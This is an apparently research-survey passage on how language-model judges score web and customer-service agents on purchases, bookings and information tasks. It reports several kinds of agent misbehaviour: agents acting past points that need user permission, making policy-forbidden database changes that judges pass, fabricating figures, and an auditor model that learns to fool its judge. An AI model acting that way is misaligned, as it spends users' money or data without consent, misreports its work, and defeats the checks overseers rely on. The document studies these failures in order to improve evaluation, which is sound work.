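Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, take the opposite position on where a purchase ends. Their benchmark has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. For each task, a person completes the steps and identifies the network request that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent later triggers that request, software in the browser records its contents and blocks it from reaching the website, so the agent can press the final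 button without anyone being charged.

The judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run with the person's. Its instructions are to fail an agent that never clicks the payment button when the task requires payment. Even when the task is only to proceed to checkout, the agent must at least try to fill in the checkout form and click the payment button. The benchmark supplies a fake credit card for this.

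In one task, the agent had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put one of each in the cart, for a subtotal of $46, and opened the checkout page. It entered an email address and a name, and the record ends while it was typing the street address. Under the pending-purchase rule, either the cart or the checkout page would be enough for this attempt to pass. ClawBench's judge marked it as a failure. Zhang and colleagues describe the case as a lack of commitment, although the run could equally have been interrupted.

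A fair number of agents fail at the final steps. The researchers read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs. Seven had stopped before the final submission, and eight had run into bot defences, the most common problem. For six of the eight models tested, many failures occurred at the final confirmation. A benchmark that stopped at the cart would miss these failures, at least for tasks that have a cart.

Comparing an attempt with a single reference purchase can also make the judge too strict. A DoorDash task asked for a Big Mac and one 20-piece McNuggets with the fastest delivery. The agent added a Big Mac and an item called "20 Chicken McNuggets (Serves 2)", which looks like what the user wanted. The judge counted the McNuggets as an error because they weren't two separate 10-piece portions, which is presumably how the reference purchase included them. The attempt should have failed anyway, since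 the agent never selected the fastest delivery or submitted a valid order. If it had done both, the judge could still have failed it over the McNuggets.

A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure greatly overstates how reliable the judge was. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the reviewer passed 47 of the 51 Sonnet 4.6 runs that the judge passed, so the judge seems far more dependable on that model.

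Blocking the final request also requires someone to complete each task beforehand to find the right request. Explorer couldn't have done this because its tasks are formed only as the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues also had to exclude tasks whose effects they couldn't contain by blocking one request.

### Arguments for and against stopping at the cart

The best argument for the pending-purchase rule is that it lets evaluators test purchases on live shops, at a few cents per verdict and with little risk of a real order. It also covers much of what makes a purchase difficult, because the agent has to find the right product, choose its options and operate an unfamiliar site before it reaches the cart. The exact-cart results support this, since even the best of the eight agents filled the cart correctly only 57% of the time, in a simulated shop with no web pages to navigate. Those were fairly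 small models, though, and stronger ones may fill the cart correctly more often.

If reaching the cart or checkout page counts as success, an agent can pass a task that begins with "buy" without getting the user the product. The verdict also doesn't show whether the agent can handle the difficulties that come after the cart, such as address forms, delivery options and payment errors. A success rate measured this way therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent completes purchases.

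Pahuja and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about 30,000 of the accepted trajectories, in which purchases end before payment. A model that imitates them will plausibly learn to stop there too. That habit suits an assistant that should ask before spending the user's money, but not an agent whose user has already approved the order. Their experiments don't test whether the trained models would continue if allowed to. The hesitation that ClawBench found doesn't prove that models learn this habit, because nothing links it to such training data.

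For most live evaluations, the sensible compromise is to stop the agent before payment but judge the result more strictly. The judge should require the final cart or checkout page to show the requested item, options and quantity, with nothing extra. It should fail an attempt that ends with an empty cart, whatever the agent clicked. For a booking, it should require the agent to reach the last page before confirmation, with the right dates and number of people. The developer should report attempts that pass as ready to pay rather than as purchases.

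### How well Explorer's judge was tested

Pahuja and colleagues tested their trained models on 100 new tasks from the same pipeline, carried out on live websites. The same judge that had filtered the training data decided which attempts succeeded:

| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explorer-7B (based on Qwen2-VL-7B) | 6% | 18% |
| Explorer-4B (based on Phi-3.5V) | 1% | 17% |
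| GPT-4o, for comparison | 16% | – |

The paper calls the test a sanity check, but also reports that the trained models surpass GPT-4o. Their lead is one or two tasks out of 100. The models were trained on attempts that this judge had accepted, so any behavior that the judge accepts but that doesn't help the user, possibly including stopping at the checkout, could have raised their scores.

Explorer's lead over GPT-4o disappears on Mind2Web-Live, which uses a different scoring method and checks whether the agent passes through the key nodes of each task. GPT-4o completed 25.3% of 83 tasks, Explorer-7B 19.3% and Explorer-4B 18.1%. The untrained versions of the two Explorer models completed 14.5% and 2.4% respectively, so the training data still helped when Explorer's judge wasn't used. The tasks also differ between the benchmarks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the judge alone.

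GPT-4o's 16% also gives context for the pipeline's 53.1%. The same model did the work in both cases, but in the pipeline it could change the task to match what it had managed to do, while in the test the task was fixed.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, has no comparison of the judge with people. The version published that July adds one, based on 100 random trajectories:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
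|---|---:|---:|
| People say success | 39 | 5 |
| People say failure | 14 | 42 |

The judge and the people agreed on 81 trajectories, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62. The judge passed 14 of the 56 failures, a false positive rate of 25%, and rejected 5 of the 44 successes, a false negative rate of 11%. It passed 53 trajectories in total, including those 14 failures, so if the sample is representative, around 25,000 of the 94,000 accepted trajectories didn't accomplish their task.

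The table doesn't separate purchases from other tasks, so it can't show whether the pending-purchase rule made the judge better or worse. Pahuja and colleagues also don't say whether the people applied the rule. If they did, both they and the judge counted a sofa left in a cart as bought, and the 81% measures how well the judge followed the rule. Otherwise, some of the 14 false positives may be purchases that were never completed.

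## Purchases and bookings: stopping where the user's permission is needed

A judge that follows the pending-purchase rule passes an attempt once the product is in the cart, whether or not the user has allowed the agent to pay. Researchers at Microsoft later adopted a rule that makes the verdict depend on that permission. The agent should complete the purchase if it has permission, and otherwise take it as far as it can and then stop.

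### What counts as a critical point

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, describe a small web agent that works from screenshots, along with the system that produced its training data. They call the place where the agent must stop a critical point, meaning any binding transaction or agreement that requires the user's permission. Their definition covers three kinds of action:

- using personal or sensitive information, such as a name, an address, login credentials or payment details, to complete a transaction
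- communicating on the user's behalf, for example by sending an email or applying for a job
- doing something that is hard to reverse

For a flight, the critical point comes once the agent has found the flight but before it purchases or checks out anything.

Bookings often require personal information before payment. In one hotel booking on Booking.com, Fara-7B completed the search and chose the dates, then stopped when the form for the guest's details appeared. In a restaurant booking, it set the cuisine, location, date and time, and stopped before clicking "Reserve". Explorer's stopping instructions didn't cover free reservations like this one.

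### When an attempt stops and goes to verification

Two models work together to produce Fara-7B's training data. The WebSurfer operates the browser, and the Orchestrator supervises it. After each step, the Orchestrator records whether the attempt is at a critical point and whether the task seems complete. The WebSurfer can also decide to stop. These three signals determine what happens next:

| At a critical point? | Task complete? | WebSurfer stopping? | Decision |
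|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Continue |
| No | No | Yes | Undo the premature stop |
| No | Yes | No | Force the WebSurfer to stop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Send to verification |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Force the WebSurfer to stop |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Send to verification |

Suppose the task is to book a flight. While the WebSurfer compares fares, all three answers are "no" and it continues. If it tries to stop at the search results, the Orchestrator overrules it. When it reaches the page for entering the passenger's details, the critical point takes precedence over the other signals, and the WebSurfer has to stop even though it hasn't booked anything.

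The system forces a stop by disabling every other action. The WebSurfer then has to infer why it can't continue, and Fara-7B learns from that reasoning. Once the WebSurfer stops, the attempt goes to verification.

Many of the purchases that reach verification are therefore unfinished, and the verifiers have to check whether the agent chose the right thing. One of the three, for example, checks whether the product page the agent chose matches the request. Together, the verifiers agreed with people on 83.3% of attempts. They passed 16.7% of the failed attempts and rejected 18.4% of the successful ones. Those figures cover all types of task, so they don't show how well the verifiers handle attempts that end at a critical point.

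### Verdicts that depend on permission

The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues applies the same idea when it judges other agents' attempts. An attempt that stops at the critical point is a success if the user hasn't given permission to go further, and a failure if the user has. The paper calls this failure a "premature stop" in its list of errors. Crossing the critical point without permission is a "violation".

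In the face-wash task, the user asked the agent to buy the product, but the rubric required the agent only to reach the critical point. The Universal Verifier therefore doesn't treat the word "buy" as permission to pay.

The table below compares the two rules on one task, booking the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June. The assumptions are that the agent chooses the right flight whenever it gets as far as choosing one, that the airline's site holds that flight in a cart, and that a user who gives permission also supplies the passenger and card details.

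| How the attempt ends | Pending-purchase rule | Critical-point rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at the passenger details page, without permission to book | Success | Success |
| The agent stops at the same page, with permission to book | Success | Failure (premature stop) |
| The agent pays without permission | Success, read literally | Violation |
| The agent pays with permission | Success | Success |
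| A login page appears before the agent can put the flight in the cart | Failure | Failure |
| A login page appears after the flight is in the cart | Success | Unclear |

The first two attempts can have identical screenshots and actions but differ in the user's request. Under the pending-purchase rule, the request doesn't matter once the flight is in the cart. The second attempt fails under the critical-point rule because the user had already approved the booking and still has no ticket.

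An agent that pays without permission does more than the pending-purchase rule requires, but the rule does not forbid the payment. Pahuja and colleagues had little need to forbid it in the judge's prompt because separate instructions stopped their agents before payment. A developer who uses the prompt with an agent that can pay loses that protection. Rosset and colleagues list the violation as an error, but their table of example verdicts has no row for it. The sensible verdict is failure, because the user may now own a ticket they would have turned down.

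A payment made with the user's permission passes under both rules, but a developer can't easily test this on live websites because it would create a real booking. The test needs a sandbox or, as in ClawBench, software that blocks the final request.

An early login page leads to failure under both rules, because the user has no flight and the agent hasn't selected one. The Universal Verifier has a separate process score for how well the agent acted, and it can still give full marks there because it treats the page as an environment blocker. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add the product to the cart.

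The late login page is harder to classify. Fara-7B's list of personal information includes login credentials, so the page looks like a critical point, where stopping would be a success. But Rosset and colleagues list login walls as blockers, which make the outcome a failure.

In one of Fara-7B's training examples, a sign-in page counts as a proper place to stop. The task was to purchase GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The agent noted the price of the Pro plan, clicked the button for its free trial and stopped at the sign-in page. One workable rule is to pass the attempt if the user could sign in and continue from the agent's selections, and to fail it if the user would have to search again.

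### How often agents stop in time

Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B on 23 tasks in REAL, a benchmark that uses replicas of 11 popular websites, so mistakes have no real consequences. The tasks included buying an air fryer, booking a stay in Miami, emailing a colleague and posting a job advertisement. The agent stopped before the critical point in 19 of the 23 tasks, including every purchase and booking.

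In the other four tasks, the agent acted without asking. It marked emails as read in two, liked a post in one, and published a post in one. The user had explicitly asked for the emails to be marked and the post to be liked. If such a request counts as permission, only publishing the post was clearly a mistake, because the user had asked the agent to "write" it, which could have meant a draft. But some of the 19 stops would then be premature, such as the one in a task to send John Smith a connection request.

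With 23 tasks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 63% to 93%. The test recorded only where the agent stopped, so it doesn't show whether the agent had chosen the right air fryer or dates.

Rosset and colleagues have a larger sample but a less direct count. They ran the Universal Verifier on 2,957 attempts by Fara-7B and an agent built on GPT-5, across three benchmarks. It flagged about two critical-point errors, all by Fara-7B. The agents may have had few chances to cross a critical point, since live shops rarely accept an order without an account or a card. The count also leaves out any crossings the verifier failed to detect.

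### Brief closing messages

The Universal Verifier at first failed some agents that had stopped correctly. In flight and other booking tasks, these agents reached the right page with the right selections, then stopped with a brief message. The verifier penalized them because the message didn't restate the details.

Claude Code, a coding agent that Rosset and colleagues had set to improve the verifier's prompts, made the correction. It added a rule that a brief message is only a minor flaw when the screenshots show that the web agent reached the checkout or passenger details page with the correct selections. According to the paper, this fixed persistent false negatives.

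It is uncertain how much the rule helped overall, partly because the same set of changes included other rules, such as one about carts with several items. The coding agent first rejected the set because agreement with people seemed to fall. It then reran the unchanged verifier, found that an earlier high score had been partly luck, and accepted the changes on the next attempt. With identical prompts, Cohen's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs.

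The agent's message to the user can be brief, but it has to be true. If the agent stops at the passenger details page and tells the user that the flight is booked, the user has no reason to go back and finish the booking. The Universal Verifier fails attempts in which the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, and a judge should do the same here even if the agent selected everything correctly.

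### Whether a judge notices a forbidden action

The critical-point rule only works if the judge notices when an agent has acted past the point where it needed the user's permission. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested something similar with customer-service agents that change a database by calling tools instead of using a browser. The benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates an airline and a shop, each with a policy document that specifies when an agent may change a customer's booking or order.

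In one conversation, a customer asked the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

Im ran 2,160 conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The main judge, built on GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, and giving it the policy document made no difference. Because this judge had received shortened transcripts of long conversations, Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models:

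| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check, without a model | 0 | 2 |

The policy document barely affected the weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol catch every forbidden change, but that judge also marked as failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct. A majority vote would not have helped the main judge much, because that judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

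The rule check tests whether the database changed when the task called for a change, and stayed the same when it didn't. It scored perfectly, but Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if people had labelled the agent's decision as wrong and the database showed an unexpected change, and unexpected changes are exactly what the rule check detects. The result is therefore better evidence that the judges are weak than that the check is strong.

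The check also missed the error in 29 of the 53 conversations where people found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For flight bookings, such a check would catch a ticket bought without permission but not an approved purchase of the wrong ticket.

The comparison with web agents is loose, because the airline's policy forbade the cancellation the customer wanted, whereas at a critical point the user's own approval is missing. The evidence is also limited to eleven cases from two simulated businesses. Still, a judge that approves a forbidden cancellation because the conversation went smoothly could plausibly approve an unauthorised purchase for the same reason.

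Judges can also make the opposite error and report violations that did not happen. *PROBE* (2026) describes an auditing model trained to provoke policy violations from agents that use tools. During training, the number of changes that a language-model judge reported as made without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A scripted check verified none of them. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge mistook for violations.

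On websites, a developer could handle this part of the decision without the judge. The developer would label each task by whether the user has given permission, and software would record whether the agent sent the request that places the order. ClawBench's software already detects that request, although a person has to identify it for each task in advance. The judge would then only have to check the agent's selections and what it told the user.

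### Whether "buy X" grants permission

The label requires a decision about what the user's words allow. In Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, the successor to Fara-7B completes the final step after the user approves it. The paper sorts requests by whether the user has given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. These are four of its eight combinations:

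| Request | Permission? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight on a given site | No | Ask for the missing details, fill them in, then ask before submitting |
| Register for a particular workshop, with name, email and phone number supplied | No | Fill in everything, then ask before submitting |
| Book a flight, adding "You have my permission to submit the purchase" | Yes | Ask for the missing details, then submit |
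| Fill out a form with the supplied details and "Submit it" | Yes | Fill in everything and submit without pausing |

The workshop request leaves nothing for the user to decide, but the agent still has to ask, because permission depends on whether the user explicitly told it to submit, not on how detailed the request is. The third request shows that an agent with permission may still need to pause for information, so a judge shouldn't treat every pause as a premature stop.

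The agent's stopping point has also changed. Fara-7B stopped when the hotel's form for personal details appeared, whereas Fara-1.5 should obtain the details, fill in the form and stop at the submit button. The judge's criteria need to specify which behavior the developer intended.

Arguably, "buy X" should count as permission, since in ordinary language it is an instruction to make a purchase. A user who returns to find the item still at the checkout may well say that the task isn't done. ClawBench's judge follows this reading and fails an agent that never clicks the payment button, while the Universal Verifier could pass the same attempt.

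But the user usually gives the instruction before knowing what they are agreeing to, because delivery charges, baggage fees and refund terms often appear only at the checkout. The agent may also have chosen the wrong product or quantity, as often happened in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated shop. An unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer, while a wrong non-refundable ticket can cost them the whole fare.

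For purchases and paid bookings, the second argument is more convincing, at least while agents make this many mistakes. It is much weaker for small actions that the user named and can undo, such as marking an email as read, because asking again protects the user from very little. A judge could therefore require explicit permission for payments, personal data and messages to other people, and treat the user's original request as permission for the rest.

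Even when a user gives explicit permission, the judge must decide what it covers. *NOMOS* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a scripted checker on the tau2-bench policies, which require the customer to confirm changes. Of 77 disagreements, 24 concerned whether one "yes" covers a batch of announced changes or each change needs its own. Another 19 concerned the rule that the agent must list the details before the customer agrees, which the checker didn't test. The same questions arise when a user approves a trip and the agent books two separate flights, or when the fare rises after the user has agreed.

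The judge can't tell from the original task and the screenshots alone whether the user approved a purchase, because the user may have given permission partway through. It also needs the messages between the user and the agent, in order, including what the agent said it was about to buy. The developer should specify in the judge's prompt which words count as permission and what one approval covers.

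## Information-seeking tasks: judging the answer and the evidence for it

An agent can complete an information-seeking task on a live website without paying, submitting or changing anything. Judging the result is still hard, because the judge must decide whether the final answer is right without a known correct answer to compare it with.

### The criterion and the top-searched items

Pahuja and colleagues require the final answer to contain the information or state that it isn't available, so an agent that runs into an error and returns the error message has failed. They also tell the judge to consider whether the agent's actions were sufficient. In their example, a user asks for the top-searched items in a shop, so the agent should sort the items by number of searches and return the top ones. If the agent skips the sorting, the task is "likely to fail".

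Suppose that the user wants the top two items and that the shop's report looks like this when the agent opens it (the numbers are invented):

| Search term | Searches |
|---|---:|
| rain jacket | 4 |
| yoga mat | 19 |
| water bottle | 7 |
| gym bag | 31 |
| running socks | 12 |

An agent that copies the first two rows will answer "rain jacket and yoga mat". Both search terms are on the right page, but the correct answer is "gym bag and yoga mat". A judge that only checks whether the items in the answer appear in the screenshots will pass this attempt.

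The missing sort is only a warning sign. If the report has just five rows, all on the screen, an agent can pick out the two largest numbers without sorting, and the judge shouldn't fail it for skipping that step. But if the report has 200 rows over ten pages and the agent saw only the first page, it can't know which terms rank highest, even if its answer happens to be right. The word "likely" leaves the judge room for both cases. It would be more exact to instruct the judge to check whether the pages the agent saw are enough to establish the answer.

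The prompt also lacks an instruction to compare the details in the response with the screenshots. It requires the information to be in the response, and a judge would presumably fail a wrong answer if it noticed one.

### Found, delivered, supported, and enough looked at

The judge has to decide whether the agent found the information, whether it gave it to the user, whether the pages support what it wrote, and whether it looked at enough pages. Rosset and colleagues describe attempts that failed in each of these ways.

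A user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several constraints. The agent filtered for certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles and sorted them by price, lowest first. It then chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. An annotator at first trusted the attempt because the filters were right, and a judge that checked only for the sorting step would have made the same mistake.

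An agent can also have all the facts and draw the wrong conclusion. Another task was to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, so even an accurate net worth would have been for the wrong singer.

The agent attempting the Brooklyn maps task failed to deliver the answer because it extracted the map names but never returned them. The annotator at first thought the attempt was close to correct. To avoid the same mistake, a judge should check the final answer separately for each requested item.

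The evidence the agent found must support its answer. In one task, an agent had to find the main applications of an image-captioning model and its notable performance comparisons. It opened the abstract of the model's paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match those written by people. The agent's final answer gave the improvement as 6.2%. Because the source and the kind of answer were right, a judge can catch the error only by comparing the two numbers.

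The Universal Verifier fails an attempt if the agent didn't look at enough evidence to support its answer, even if the answer happens to be correct. For example, a user asked for the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, which has two divisions. The agent checked the Central Division but never viewed the Pacific Division. If the best Central team also led the conference, the answer would be right by luck. Failing such attempts suits training data, because an agent rewarded for a lucky answer may learn to stop early. In a benchmark, the same rule will undercount correct answers somewhat.

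The final answer can't show whether the agent was careful or lucky, because the text may be identical in both cases. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this by using software to insert single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the clean versions just as often because its input was the same, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

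Other recent judges divide the problem in similar ways. *DeReAct* (2026) uses a judge built on Claude Opus 4.7 that reads the whole trajectory without the reference answer and makes three yes-or-no decisions: whether the final answer follows from information in the trajectory, whether the agent used the sources the question required, and whether it admitted to guessing. The second decision matters when the user names a website, since a reseller's price doesn't answer a question about the manufacturer's. Admitting to a guess doesn't make the attempt a success, but it does warn the user. *LongSearchEval* (2026) first checks which parts of the final response the sources support, then searches the trajectory for where the incorrect parts may have originated.

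### Five relations between a claim and the screenshots

To decide whether the pages support an answer, the Universal Verifier sorts claims into five categories:

| Category | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the screenshots show the opposite of the claim | A booking calendar is visible, but the agent reports that there is no booking system. | Failure |
| Fabrication: the claim has no basis in the evidence | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot. | Failure |
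| Omission: the agent did not view everything it needed, and the missing thing is commonly known to exist | The agent ranks hockey teams without viewing the second division. | Failure |
| Supported inference from absence: no page shows the thing, and it is not commonly known to exist | No booking option appears anywhere, and the agent reports that online booking is not available. | Success |
| Visual confirmation: the agent omits a justification, but the screenshots confirm the result | The user wanted female cardiologists. The agent doesn't mention their gender, but the photos support the choice. | Success |

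The 6.2% figure is a contradiction because the agent had seen the abstract. If it had never opened the abstract, the figure would be a fabrication. The judge can prove a contradiction from a single screenshot, but to call something a fabrication it has to check that no page the agent saw supports the claim. If the judge receives only selected screenshots and the relevant one is missing, a price that the agent copied correctly will look invented.

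An agent can fabricate a claim that happens to be true. In a task about UPS pick-up points, the agent identified the locations and listed services that sounded normal for UPS, but no screenshot showed them. It is reasonable to fail this attempt even though the services are probably on offer, because the user asked the agent to look them up and some locations may not offer all of them.

Evidence can also concern a different provider, product or date from the claim, so the judge has to check that they match. In a task about house cleaning, the agent filtered for weekly service on one platform but recommended a provider it had found elsewhere, with no evidence that this provider offered weekly cleaning.

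Visual confirmation is the most lenient category. It prevents the judge from failing a correct answer because the agent left out an explanation. However, a photo is weak evidence of a doctor's gender, and a judge should prefer a statement on the profile page if there is one.

### "The information is not available"

A judge has to accept "not available" as an answer because it is sometimes true, and a judge that always required a positive answer would reward agents for inventing one. But accepting "not available" can also let an agent pass without searching.

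Rosset and colleagues give an example where "not available" could be a complete answer. The user asks what it costs to select a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, and asks the agent to say if there are no flights. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether there are direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price, which count only if a flight exists. In the recorded attempt, flights did exist, and the agent earned 1 of those 4 points. If there had been none, an agent that correctly said so could have scored 9 out of 9. If the last 4 points always counted, the same correct answer would have scored 9 out of 13, or 0.69.

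*Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark of long search tasks, has examples of the opposite. One task was to determine whether the actor Chris Evans can be connected to any US president born before 1920 in at most three steps, through family or political relationships. Perplexity Pro Search replied that, after an extensive review, it had found no evidence of a connection. A connection exists, and people and stronger search systems can find it. The reply mentioned that Evans's uncle had served in Congress, which was an obvious lead.

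The other example is an open-source agent, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, which was asked to find three brands that had won certain fashion awards at least twice and answered that it could not complete the request. Its log shows that it wrongly concluded it had no search tool and never ran a search. This reply fails the criterion outright because the agent said only that it could not do the task, not whether the information exists. The Perplexity reply is more dangerous because a judge that reads only the text would accept it as an explicit statement that there is nothing to find.

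Rosset and colleagues count giving up after a single failed attempt as insufficient effort, which the agent could have avoided. They count a discontinued product or a search with no matching results as outside its control. But the number of attempts is only a rough guide. An airline's own search form can settle in one query whether it has a flight on a given day, while ten web searches may not establish that an actor has no connection to a president. The judge should ask whether the agent looked in a place where the information would have appeared if it existed. Applied to a few cases, this gives:

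| What the record shows | Verdict on "not available" |
|---|---|
| The airline's search form, with the right dates and airports, returns no flights. | Success |
| The same form returns no flights, but the agent entered the wrong month. | Failure |
| The agent viewed all the relevant pages of a restaurant's site, and none offers online booking. | Success |
| The agent ran one general web search and stopped when the first results didn't help. | Failure |
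| The page that should hold the information didn't load. | Failure |

In the last case, the agent should report that it could not open the page. Answering "not available" would be false or at least unproven, since the page may contain the information.

### *Mind2Web 2*: a tree of criteria for long answers

The answers discussed so far are short, but search agents also write reports of hundreds or thousands of words, with dozens of facts and a source for each. *Mind2Web 2* has 130 tasks that call for such answers, and people who tried a sample of them visited 110 web pages per task on average. Many of the right answers change over time, so the developers wrote a separate judging program for each task, with a tree of criteria.

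Each leaf of the tree is a simple check that scores 0 or 1. The scores then move up the tree. Some criteria are critical, which means that failing one fails everything directly above it. The score s(v) of a criterion v with others beneath it is:

- 0, if any critical criterion directly beneath v scores less than 1
- otherwise, the average score of the non-critical criteria directly beneath v
- 1, if everything directly beneath v is critical and scores 1

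Suppose the user asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, and only the budget is critical. If the agent keeps to the budget and gets four pieces right, it scores 4/5 = 0.8. If it exceeds the budget, it scores 0. Each piece also has its own critical requirements, so a wardrobe that fails even one of them scores 0. The attempt counts as a success only if the overall score is 1.

Some checks depend on earlier ones. When the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the program skips the email check if the agent found the wrong paper.

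The program uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in two roles. As an extractor, it pulls names, prices and links out of the answer, with instructions to return nothing for a missing item instead of supplying one. As a verifier, it receives one claim with the text and a screenshot of the cited page, and decides whether the page supports the claim. If the page is irrelevant or won't open, the claim counts as unsupported. The developers save the cited pages before the evaluation so the verifier can check a price against the page roughly as it was when the agent answered.

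Unlike the Universal Verifier, this judge isn't given the trajectory, so it can fail an agent that opened the right page. In one task about fellowships, Operator opened the correct page but cited a URL that differed from the real one by a few words. That is a fair failure for an answer that depends on its sources, because the user can't check the claim from the link.

Without the trajectory, the judge also can't tell whether the agent searched enough. The developers mostly avoid this problem by leaving out tasks with words such as "cheapest" or "list all", unless a fixed answer or set of sources can settle them. The Porsche request would be hard to include, since the cheapest car can change whenever someone sells or lists one. The method also assumes that cited pages are truthful and requires each claim to be checkable on a single page.

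To test the judge, the developers took 15 tasks with two answers each. A person who knew the tasks but had not worked on the judging programs agreed with all 15 trees, suggesting small changes to two of them. The same person then made 720 leaf checks by hand and disagreed with the judge on 35. An experienced developer of the programs reviewed these with the evaluator, and they attributed them as follows:

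| Cause of the disagreement | Number |
|---|---:|
| The human evaluator made a mistake. | 27 |
| Necessary information was in a collapsed part of the page. | 4 |
| The verifier was too strict or too lenient. | 3 |
| Two sources gave different years. | 1 |

*Mind2Web 2* counts 7 errors in 720 checks, or 99.03% correct, after excluding human mistakes and conflicting sources. This figure is probably somewhat high because the evaluator and the judge originally agreed on 685 checks (95.1%), and the review covered only the other 35, so it could not find errors they shared. The figure also applies to single checks, not whole verdicts. The 7 errors were found in a set of 30 answers, so up to 7 answers could contain an incorrect check, though not every error would change the final verdict.

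Even so, the result is good evidence that a language model can judge a long answer accurately when each check is narrow and comes with the right page. Preparing the tasks and judging programs, however, took over 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. A language model wrote the first version of each program, and people then checked and corrected it in two rounds. A developer who needs to judge thousands of new requests can't do this much work for each one.

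### Rounding and trivial slips

A judge that checks every detail will find differences that no user cares about. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would accept an answer of $6 when the price is $5.95. Earlier versions of their verifier were stricter. One flagged an agent for inferring without proof that most courses on the learning platform Coursera can be audited for free.

The coding agent that later improved the verifier's prompts added a test of whether a reasonable user would say the output is useful. It also listed slips that should never cause an attempt to be marked as failed, including approximate walking times and inferences from common knowledge. According to the paper, this corrected more than ten false negatives.

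The exemption for common knowledge is risky, because the UPS services were also a plausible inference. A judge could separate the two cases by checking whether the claim answers the user's request. A remark about free auditing is background if the user wanted a course on machine learning, but a list of services needs evidence if the user asked which services a location offers.

Whether rounding is acceptable also depends on the question. An answer of $6 is fine for someone who wants a rough idea of what a sandwich costs. But if the task is to find the cheaper of two sandwiches at $5.95 and $5.99, rounding both to $6 removes the difference the user asked about. A sensible rule is to ignore an error only if it couldn't change the user's decision or make a requested item unusable. By that rule, one wrong letter in an email address is serious, but one in a brand name usually isn't.

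Names are hard to judge, even for people. The verifier in *Mind2Web 2* may accept small spelling differences, but when a human participant wrote "Lia" for the surname of the architect Liu Jiakun, the error analysis counted it as a mistake. Most readers would still have identified him, especially since the participant linked to the prize's website.

Substituting a closely related quantity for the one requested is a substantive error, although it can look trivial. The coding agent also added a rule that the number of people who work remotely is not the same as the number of remote job postings. An answer that gives the number of postings instead of the number of workers may have a correct number, a correct source and the right order of magnitude, but it does not answer the question.

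### What the judge may take from its own knowledge

What a language model learned in training can distort its verdict. The model may pass an unsupported claim because the claim sounds true, as the annotator nearly did with the UPS services, or fail a supported claim because the page conflicts with what the model learned.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured a closely related problem. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, the reference changed from Gianluigi Buffon to someone who wasn't a footballer at all. The judge's task stayed the same, since it still only had to compare the candidate with the reference. These are the results for four of the 13 judges on a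 set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other answers of the same kind:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference, so GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen model did no better than guessing. The most common mistake was to reject a candidate that matched the replacement reference. When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that agreed with the judge's own beliefs, the drop almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges understood the instructions but gave priority to their beliefs.

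Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 48.7 points with the standard prompt to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

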